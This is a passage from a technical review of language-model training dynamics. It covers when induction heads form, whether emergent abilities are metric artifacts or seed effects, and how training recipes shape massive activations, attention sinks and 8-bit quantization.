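| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula matches the trend but can be off by more than a third. Increasing context length or batch size helps less at the top of each range. Going from a context of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the measured number of updates by only about 11%, and going from a batch size of 128 to 512 cut it by 16%, compared with the 40% the formula predicts.

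Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986 across the models. This overstates how well the formula works, because both counts include B × C, which varies widely between runs. A rule that put the onset at the same update in every run would also give a strong correlation. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. In that test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still very good for a prediction based on two settings known before training starts.

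### Does model size matter?

Adding model size to the formula did not improve it. The fitted exponent for size was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.125. Over a hundredfold range of sizes, an exponent at either end of that interval would shift the onset by a factor of almost two.

The evidence is clearest between 50 and 350 million parameters, where Aoyama and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model. Above that, it comes only from Pythia, whose larger models have lower learning rates. If larger models formed the heads sooner at a fixed learning rate, the lower rate could hide this. The onsets for Pythia are also imprecise. The formula gives an onset near update 390 for its batch size of 1,024 and context length of 2,048, which falls between the checkpoints at 256 and 512. This is earlier than Yin and Steinhardt's figure of about 1,000 because it marks the start of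 the rise. Size clearly has far less effect than batch size or context length, but these runs can't show that it has no effect.

A model whose induction heads form earlier isn't necessarily better. With 1 billion tokens of training and a context length of 1,024, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. Larger batches made the heads form after fewer updates, but left too few updates for the rest of training.

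### Repeated word pairs

A longer context adds tokens to each update and also contains more repeated pairs of tokens, which make induction useful. No induction heads formed at context lengths of 4, 8 and 16, where more than 95% of text sequences contain no repeated pair.

To isolate the effect of repetition, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size and context length fixed and selected natural text so that a chosen share of the stretches of text contained a repeated pair. At a share of 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and end higher, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. Repetition could still affect the timing, since there were few runs and the correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64.

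Aoyama and colleagues then split repetition into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", two of the seven words have occurred before, so the frequency is 2/7. The second "the" is again followed by "cat", but the second "cat" is followed by "ran" instead of "sat", so the reliability is 1/2.

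They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text, set frequency and reliability separately in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models with a context length of 64. Heads formed above approximately this boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For the predicted prefix-matching score to reach 0.5, reliability has to be about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, and only 0.20 at 0.5. This boundary isn't a sharp limit, and induction heads did form at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

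Reliability matters more than frequency for the formation of induction heads. Heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs. If a token has many different successors in the context, copying an earlier one is usually a mistake, however often the token occurs.

The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, frequency averages 0.17 and reliability 0.07. By the formula, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.30 to form at that frequency, yet they form on this text at this context length. The mismatch probably arises because the artificial text applies the same repetition rates to every token. In real text, a name may repeat very reliably while most other words hardly do, and the average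 doesn't show this.

A further test used text generated from fully artificial rules. When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, no induction heads formed. When both were 0.9, heads formed as long as each token depended on the one before it. Other properties of the data mattered only near the boundary between heads forming and not forming. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if tokens fell into categories and a few were very common while most were rare, as in natural language. By another measure, based on a head's effect on the logits, heads also formed in some cases where tokens did not depend on their neighbours.

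*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, with no sign that especially useful text triggered the abrupt transition. When the researchers moved influential samples into updates 1,400 to 1,500, the samples helped the heads form whether they came from before, during or after the transition. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window, although 100 updates is a short interruption. The model seems to learn steadily from repetition, with the suddenness coming from how the parts of the circuit interact.

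### What has to be in place first

Singh and colleagues used clamping to study that interaction. Their two-layer network was given two handwritten characters with labels and had to label a third character from one of the same two classes. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help. The network first reached a plateau at 50% accuracy, where it had learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

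| Part supplied from the start | Loss during training |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 updates |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Attention to the previous token and copying of its content | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 updates |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 updates |
| All the steps needed to find the matching character | Smooth fall, no plateau |

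From these results, Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into three parts. One carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the current token to that information, and one copies the label to the output.

Data can delay induction heads by slowing the learning of either part. Increasing the number of character classes slowed matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Aoyama and colleagues' formula can't show whether this happens, because all their runs on natural text used the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

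Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived almost the same three parts mathematically. In a simplified two-layer transformer, they found that just three numbers account for the formation of the induction head: how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the query attends to the matching label, and how strongly the network outputs what it retrieved. They proved that these numbers grow in a fixed order and that the total time the head takes to form increases with the square of the context length.

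Muşat and colleagues trained on only one prediction per sequence, so a longer context delayed learning by adding wrong items to choose from without adding predictions to learn from. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also found that longer contexts delay learning, in a task where the model must recall an associated item. In natural text, a longer context also brings more predictions per update and more repeated pairs. These benefits at first outweigh the harder search, so induction heads form after fewer updates. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the harder search eventually outweighs the benefits. Some of their runs with very long contexts do seem to form heads later, so applying the formula to modern context lengths would be unwise.

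### What the formula leaves out

Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models with a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight decay of 0.1 and the same learning-rate schedule. The formula therefore has no term for these settings, or for the optimizer, and a run with a different learning rate could form induction heads at a very different time. Every model in the fit is also a standard transformer.

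The learning rate can determine whether an induction head forms at all. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) tested a modified form of attention that can perform induction in a single layer. At one setting, the network learned nothing with a constant learning rate but formed an induction head when the learning rate was scaled to suit the setting. The experiment had only 11 runs and used an unusual design, so we can infer little from it about ordinary transformers. But it shows that failure at a single learning rate is weak evidence that an architecture can't learn induction.

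Changing the architecture during training has a smaller effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) started with a four-layer model and made it deeper by duplicating layers. Early additions briefly weakened prefix matching. The twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from only four heads in the original model.

The formula also assumes random initial weights. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) started some models from networks already trained on 100 million words of English, or on sequences of parts of speech. Both kinds formed induction heads earlier than a randomly initialized model. Their advantage in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) peaked at about 30% and 17%, respectively, and mostly disappeared once the randomly initialized model had formed its own induction heads, between 15 and 30 million words into training.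 Models first trained on an artificial language of matching brackets also had an early advantage in perplexity, but they formed induction heads no earlier.

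## How model size and random seed affect sudden capabilities

Induction heads start to form at about the same time in small and large models, but other capabilities seem to depend strongly on size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, which they call emergent. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, and they needed 175 billion for four- and five-digit numbers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Google's PaLM did no better than chance until it reached 540 billion parameters.

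If performance stays flat and then jumps as models get larger, researchers can't predict what a larger model will do from the performance of smaller ones. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to forecast dangerous capabilities.

### Can the metric create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Exact-match accuracy gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then

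exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which they admit is not true. For a ten-token answer it gives:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 increases exact-match accuracy more than fivefold. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a model will usually get none of 100 test questions right, so it seems to have no ability. Longer answers need higher per-token accuracy to reach the same exact-match score, which fits GPT-3's later success on longer numbers.

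Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic depend on how performance is measured. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact match but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also deliberately created a jump in networks that compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly.

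Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, finding on six tasks that the loss improved at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance. But they argued that partial credit can't explain jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since a model gets full credit when the right option is its most probable one and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

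This answer is less complete than the one for arithmetic. Each question can cross the threshold at a different model size, so the average over hundreds of questions jumps only if many cross at about the same size. The GPT-3 evidence is also coarse because it covers only four model sizes, none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and a fairly abrupt change could have occurred in that range.

### Hundreds of seeds at each size

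Both sides mostly plotted one model per size. In work first posted in February 2025, Zhao and colleagues instead trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote the answer in reverse order and had position markers as hints. One set of networks had 1 to 12 layers with eight heads per layer, and another had six layers with 1 to 12 heads per layer.

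At the smallest size, every run failed. From three layers or two heads upwards, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. The most common result jumped from failure to success only at a larger size. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish the minimum capacity for the task from the size at which most runs succeed. A researcher with one run per size would probably notice only the size at which most runs succeed and mistake it for the minimum.

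Exact-match scoring did not cause the split into two groups. Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of each answer and averaged it over the test examples. The runs still fell into two groups, even though this measure varies continuously with the network's probabilities. The measure counts only the worst token in each answer, but that choice was reasonable because errors are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them.

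Suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful runs 90%, and that the success rate rises from 20% to 60% as networks get larger (the numbers are invented). The mean score is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

at the smaller size and 56% at the larger one. At a success rate of 40%, it is 39%. The mean therefore climbs steadily, while the most common result stays at 5% until half the runs succeed and then jumps to 90%.

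With one run at each of the two sizes, there is a 48% chance that the smaller network fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like a sudden capability. There is a 44% chance that both fail or both succeed, and an 8% chance that the larger network looks worse. In a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues picked the two most extreme of 250 seeds, one with an abrupt curve and one with an almost straight one. A seed has no fixed meaning across sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws.

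The counting task gives better evidence of a minimum depth. One-layer networks of every width counted almost perfectly at familiar lengths, but none learned to count beyond the training length. With four layers, mean accuracy fell and then rose as width increased. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the mean dipped because fewer runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width, so poor tuning may also have contributed.

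### Restarting only the top of a language model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive for most researchers, so Zhao and colleagues started with the finished model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and its output head (the part that produces the logits) with random weights, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For each mixture, they did this with 80 different sets of random weights.

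| Share of MMLU in the data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near zero in most runs |
| 10% | Two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | Around 25% or more in all 80 runs |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a run near zero has not learned to answer in the required format. The split at 10% therefore mainly separates runs that learned the format from runs that didn't, although some runs in the upper group also recovered part of the model's knowledge.

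Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used the loss on the test questions, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). At 5%, the loss also separated groups of failed runs that accuracy did not distinguish. The loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so the split was specific to the task.

With 10% MMLU data, every run of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around 25% or more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because they trained the larger model for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two.

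Partial reinitialisation is a limited substitute for training from scratch because all 80 runs start with the same lower layers, which retain what they learned in the original training. The experiment shows that a language model can relearn a missing piece in an all-or-nothing way, but it does not measure how often a new model would fail to learn it. The shared layers probably make the runs more alike than independent models would be, and the short further training may cause more of them to fail.

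Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a grammar task, with 80 seeds per setting. The models turned statements into questions, and the training examples fitted either of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The rules differ on sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Most three-layer models scored around 70% on such sentences. Six-layer models behaved more systematically, with most scoring 100% and some scoring 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

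Evidence on how much results vary between runs of larger models trained from scratch is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight training runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied widely, even when only the initial weights differed. But in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three training runs of 3-billion-parameter models had average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5.

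In the PolyPythias runs, van der Wal and colleagues found similar accuracy across nearly all seeds of each model size, but models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. Agreement between a seed's individual answers and those of the original run ended at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of these experiments has enough runs to show whether large models trained from scratch fall into two groups on particular capabilities.

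### When Pythia models acquire a capability

In June 2026, Baherwani and colleagues also measured when capabilities appeared within each training run. They used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable. On a prompt that repeats a string of numbers, all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Among the runs that succeeded, the timing varied widely between seeds, but larger models succeeded earlier on average.

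They found the same trend for repeating a word, continuing a numbered list and indirect-object identification. Even models about as large as GPT-2 Small often lacked the last of these abilities.

The probability of the right token also jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so the sudden change was not just an effect of requiring that token to be ranked first. But late checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so the change could have been gradual between them. The larger Pythia models' lower learning rates are unlikely to explain the trend with size, since lower rates would probably delay a capability.

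### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the jump by taking the checkpoint before the onset and giving 16 of its heads the attention patterns they had later. With fewer heads they recovered less, and no single head accounted for the change. On the number prompt, one head attended to the previous token and another found the token to copy, and the model needed both. In the sentence with two names, the last position at first attended strongly to "John", the wrong answer, but at the next checkpoint most of that attention had moved to "Mary".

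In seven runs of the largest model, the heads that mattered for one number prompt only partly matched those that mattered for another. On average, two prompts shared 6 of their 16 heads, when chance would give one or two. The overlap ranged from two heads in one run to ten in another. So the model reuses some heads for the same task, but the heads found on one prompt may describe the capability poorly.

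*Copying Before Suppression* covers a much longer interval than the gap between two checkpoints. It traces the early dip in indirect-object identification accuracy below 50% to heads that copy the repeated name before another head has learned to suppress it. Putting the suppressing head's final weights into the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement in the logit difference between the two names, in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

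The early preference for the wrong name occurred in all nine additional runs at 160 million parameters, with accuracy falling to between 15% and 36%. When a model solves a given prompt may vary greatly between seeds, but some of what happens before then is very consistent.

### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to find out what delays the right attention pattern. In the bit task described earlier, they varied the number of input bits and the size of the set that determines each output bit:

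- With 8 input bits, a one-layer transformer could learn sets of any size.
- With 16, sets of about half the bits were the hardest.
- With 32, the network almost always failed within 10,000 updates unless the set was a single bit or all of them.

Part of the reason may be the number of possible sets of bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. This can't be the whole explanation, because there are only 496 ways to choose two bits from 32.

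A second task tested the effect of context length with a simpler pattern. The network predicted successive states of a row of coloured cells, where each new colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. The loss plateaued for longer on longer rows, and with 512 cells per row the network made no progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers biased every attention head toward the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 updates at any row length. Changing the number of rules or colours barely affected the plateau, unless the task became too hard to learn.

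More attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately for a useful pattern. With the total width fixed at 128, a network with 128 one-dimensional heads quickly learned the bit task. But heads that small slowed learning on the cell task, probably because they could not hold enough information about the current rule. Networks with 8 or 12 layers failed the bit task, while extra layers improved results on the cell task when there were many rules.

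The advantage of larger language models may therefore come partly from having more heads. Pythia could provide a test, since its 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads and its 1-billion-parameter model has only 128. If the number of heads matters most, the 1-billion-parameter model should acquire capabilities later than the smaller one, but Baherwani and colleagues did not include it.

MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines information across positions using learned weights that stay the same for every input, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse on the cell task, where it had to learn the same local pattern separately at each position. Five other architectures, including Mamba, did worse than the transformer on both tasks. MLP-Mixer's advantage may not carry over to language, because the relevant positions are fixed in these tasks, while an induction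 head has to find them from the content of the text.

### The limits of a single prompt

Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt per task because different prompts for the same task had different onsets. This makes the jump easier to see, but the measured onset is specific to that prompt rather than to a general capability. A model trained with a given seed could jump late on one prompt and early on another. If the jumps on many prompts happen at different times, the model's average performance may improve gradually.

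Their criterion is also strict, because the right token must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. *Copying Before Suppression* uses an easier test, a choice between two names, on which the official 160-million-parameter model scores close to 100% by the end of training. When its score was lowest, the model's most probable next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts, so a test of the top token would not have detected its preference for the wrong name. Running both tests on the same prompts and seeds would show how much of the variation in onset comes from the choice of test.

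### What remains of each position

Schaeffer and colleagues are right about many of the published curves. More than 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, used exact match or multiple-choice scoring. That percentage is only a count of the metrics used, so it doesn't show that the rest remain sudden under better metrics, as Zhao and colleagues take it to. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the known examples are products of the analysis, not that language models can't have emergent abilities.

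Wei and colleagues are right that some abrupt changes are real. The evidence includes the groups that Zhao and colleagues found in the loss and the jumps in probability in the Pythia runs. Du and colleagues also found tasks on which models stay at chance until their pretraining loss falls below some value η, even with a continuous metric. If the number of training tokens is fixed and the loss follows the usual scaling law, this happens at a size of

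N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of size can remove, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. A threshold in loss then looks like a threshold in size. But training on more tokens also lowers the loss, so the critical size is not a fixed property of the ability. Wei and colleagues had said themselves that it could change with better data or training.

A sharp threshold is also possible in theory. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) examines how attention heads take on distinct roles as the amount of training data grows. In a simplified, mathematically solvable model, heads specialize at an exact ratio of training examples to dimensions, and weaker patterns in the data require a higher ratio. In small language models, heads that track grammatical relations also appeared over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. The threshold is exact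 only when the number of dimensions is very large, and it concerns data instead of model size, but the result shows that a sudden change need not come from the metric or from chance differences between runs.

The claim that a capability appears at one particular size is much harder to defend. For some tasks, networks below a minimum size seem to fail, while success in a range of sizes above it seems to depend on the seed. A useful forecast would therefore give the probability of success at each size, but nobody has shown that these probabilities can be extrapolated from small models to the largest ones. Even with an accurate forecast of 60%, a developer who can afford only one training run would not know whether the new model will have the capability.

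## Whether massive activations and attention sinks come from size or training recipe

Researchers have retrained networks with different settings and found that extremely large activations depend heavily on the training setup and the architecture. A small number of these activations can make a language model hard to compress. In 2022, this problem seemed to appear once models passed a certain size, because simple forms of 8-bit quantization worked on models with a few billion parameters but failed on larger ones.

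### Large activations and 8-bit compression

The simplest 8-bit method divides every number in a matrix by the largest absolute value, multiplies by 127, and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the largest value is 2, a value of 0.2 becomes 13, which converts back to about 0.205. If the largest value is 60, 0.2 rounds to zero, as does every other value with magnitude below about 0.24. A single outlier can therefore erase most of the information in the matrix.

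In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outliers, all in the same six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

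They then compressed models of five sizes and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

| Parameters | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Simplest 8-bit method | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Finer scaling, outlier dimensions kept at 16 bits | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With the simplest method, the 13-billion-parameter model performed worse than the model half its size. Keeping the few outlier dimensions at 16 bits fixed this. The outliers also seemed to spread suddenly. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions affected rose from 35% to 75%.

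The evidence for a size threshold was weaker than it looked. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the spread of outliers against perplexity instead of size, the curve was smooth, and they concluded that size was only one factor among many. The models on either side of the jump also came from different projects. The 6-billion-parameter model was EleutherAI's GPT-J, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model was Meta's. The simplest quantization method harmed the smallest model most, although a finer method brought that model's perplexity down to 25.72.

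### The same architecture with another recipe

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the size explanation by retraining models. They started with models of 410 million parameters, which compression harmed little, and then moved the comparison to 6 billion. Every version had the same architecture, and nearly all were about equally good before compression. Compressing to 8 bits lowered the average score on eight tasks by 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001.

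More dropout made the loss worse. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, reduced the loss in runs with very low weight decay. Models trained in fp16 lost more than those trained in bf16, and in one layer their rounding error after compression was 6.9 times larger. Both are common 16-bit number formats, but bf16 uses eight bits for the exponent and fp16 only five, so bf16 covers a far wider range of magnitudes.

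The researchers used the best recipe to train models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. In different places, the paper reports changes in the larger model's performance ranging from a 0.26% loss to a 0.08% gain. Meta's OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, lost about 42% on three of the tasks.

This is strong evidence that size alone doesn't make compression fail. It doesn't show what went wrong with OPT, because every recipe lost less than 2% except one whose extreme dropout made the model itself poor. The experiment also provides little evidence about outliers as Dettmers and colleagues defined them. Their threshold of 6 was too high to identify outlier dimensions in any of the retrained versions, and looser versions of their definition did not clearly track the damage from compression.

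### From a large value to an attention sink

Massive activations are larger and much rarer than outlier features, which can affect most token positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as values above 100 that are at least 1,000 times the median in their layer. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in only two channels (dimensions of the residual stream), at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay nearly constant regardless of the input text. The tokens that carry them are also attention sinks.

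Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the connection in the Llama and Qwen model families. They call the large values spikes. Both families use the pre-norm design, in which each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. A spike then produces a sink in five steps:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards one particular direction. Full stops and line breaks get similar treatment because many early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.
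2. An early feed-forward block amplifies that direction. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers.
3. The residual stream carries the large values through the middle of the network. Blocks there typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, until one near the end adds almost the same values with the opposite sign and cancels them.
4. Before each block in between, normalisation turns the token's vector into nearly the same vector every time.
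5. Attention heads compute a key from this vector, so the key hardly changes from text to text. In some heads, the queries from other tokens usually match it better than they match ordinary keys, and attention goes there by default.

The amplification in the second step is strong because the feed-forward block multiplies two projections of its input together. In an affected channel, the output is roughly

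output ≈ λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s the special direction and λ a large constant. A token ten times better aligned with s gets an output a hundred times larger. All the affected channels respond to almost the same direction, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. Position matters far more than meaning: 99.65% of the tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary cause a spike when they come first.

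The normalisation in the fourth step is

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of channels and ‖h‖ the length of the vector. Suppose that d is 4,096, two channels hold 2,000 and 1,000, and all the others are about 1. After normalisation, the two channels hold 57.2 and 28.6 and the others about 0.03. Almost everything specific to the token is gone. If both spikes double, the large values are still 57.2 and 28.6, so a bigger spike makes little further difference to the heads.

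Attention sinks may arise differently in other models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink partly to a constant that the model adds to every query. Removing that constant substantially weakened the sink but did not eliminate it. Removing the weights that carry the massive activations into the keys did not eliminate it either.

### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

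Sun and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time. They measured the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is roughly the share of attention heads that send much of their attention to the first token.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
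| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 291 | 4.1% |
| A gate on each head | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

Sandwich normalisation also normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so no block can add an enormous value. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each value separately, so a spike can't shrink the rest of the vector and loses its use in the fourth step above. Both changes removed most of the spike, left plenty of sinks, and did not make the model worse at predicting text.

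The last row shows the reverse. Training the model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context made the spike ten times larger and removed most of the sinks. With a minimum of 2,048 tokens, the sink ratio was 1.2% and the largest activation was still 7,193.

Sinks can therefore form without spikes, and a huge spike isn't enough to produce many sinks. Spikes may still play a part in the sinks of an ordinary pre-norm model. The DynamicTanh network also used its first token as a sink, but it formed that sink in a different way, much as networks with the same accuracy can rely on different circuits. Given these results, developers who want an easily compressed model can try to remove the spikes without worrying about the sinks.

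The feed-forward block was not necessary for massive activations or attention sinks either. With a purely linear block in its place, the largest activation was 688 and the sink ratio was 58.9%. A network can easily build a large spike in one step by multiplying two projections, but it can also build a smaller one gradually over many layers.

Head dimension, the length of each head's queries and keys, had one of the largest effects on sinks. Reducing it from 128 to 8 also made the attention layers much smaller, so Sun and colleagues ran a second comparison with the total dimension across heads fixed. The sink ratio was 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions, 46.0% with 32 heads of 128, and 52.1% with 16 heads of 256. They suggest that a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others.

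The study reports one value per setup and no spread across seeds, so the difference between 44.7% and 46.0% may be noise. A fall from 46% to 4% is almost certainly too large to be noise.

### Giving each head an off switch

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found a simple way to remove most sinks. They multiply the output of each attention head by a gate:

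gated output = Y × σ(XW)

Here Y is the head's usual output, X the normalised vector at the current position and W a set of learned weights. The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, so a gate near 0 switches the head off. The first token received an average of 46.7% of attention in the baseline model and 4.8% in the model with the gate.

The gate also improved the models. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, while adding a similar number of parameters as extra query heads lowered it only to 5.953. With gates, a 48-layer model trained well at a learning rate of 0.008, where the ungated version did badly.

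Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of gate. Giving each head its own gate that depends on the current vector nearly eliminated both spikes and sinks. The other gates were much less effective. The sink ratio was 41.3% with a learned gate of fixed value, 41.1% with a gate that depended only on position, and 31.2% with a single gate shared by all the heads at a position. A head apparently needs a way to contribute nothing in some contexts and something in others. Without a gate, it can get much the same effect by attending to a token that has little to pass on.

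### Weight decay and the height of the peak

The architecture doesn't determine which channels carry the spikes. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three seeds of Pythia-410M and found no overlap between their three largest sink channels:

- channels 357, 130 and 966 in the default run;
- channels 110, 345 and 27 with the first alternative seed;
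- channels 424, 584 and 216 with the second.

In the default run, the three leading channels at the end of training were already the top three by about update 4,000 of 143,000. Channel numbers don't correspond between models, even models that differ only in seed. Within a model, the leading channels are partly redundant. At update 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

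The paper also explains what limits the size of a massive activation. In a small model trained with different amounts of weight decay, the peak was approximately proportional to the decay strength λ raised to the power −1/2. Ten times the decay gives

10^(−1/2) ≈ 0.32

or about a third of the peak. This is what one would expect if the optimizer's push on the activation m weakens as m grows, while weight decay pulls harder. In simplified form,

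rate of change of m = c/m − λm

The two terms balance when m = √(c/λ). McClendon and colleagues inferred the c/m term from the same experiment, so the equation isn't independent evidence for the result. But it also predicts that m grows with the square root of time while decay is negligible, and the weights that write to the channel did grow that way before the peak.

They also continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation at the sink token kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate was falling as usual. This is direct evidence that weight decay turns growth into decline, at least for the median. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off rather than falling.

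At the usual weight-decay strength, the largest channel's activation fell even though the weights that write to it grew slightly, so shrinking weights alone don't explain the decline. McClendon and colleagues don't know why it happened. The square-root rule covers only the rise and the peak.

Stronger weight decay was associated with smaller outliers or less damage from compression at about 50 million parameters here, at 6 billion in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, and at 7 billion in Sun and colleagues' runs. The exponent comes only from small models.

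### When the ratio rises and the peak falls

McClendon and colleagues also found that two common measures of a massive activation, its absolute size and its max-to-median ratio, can move in opposite directions. The ratio is the largest value in the token's vector divided by the median value.

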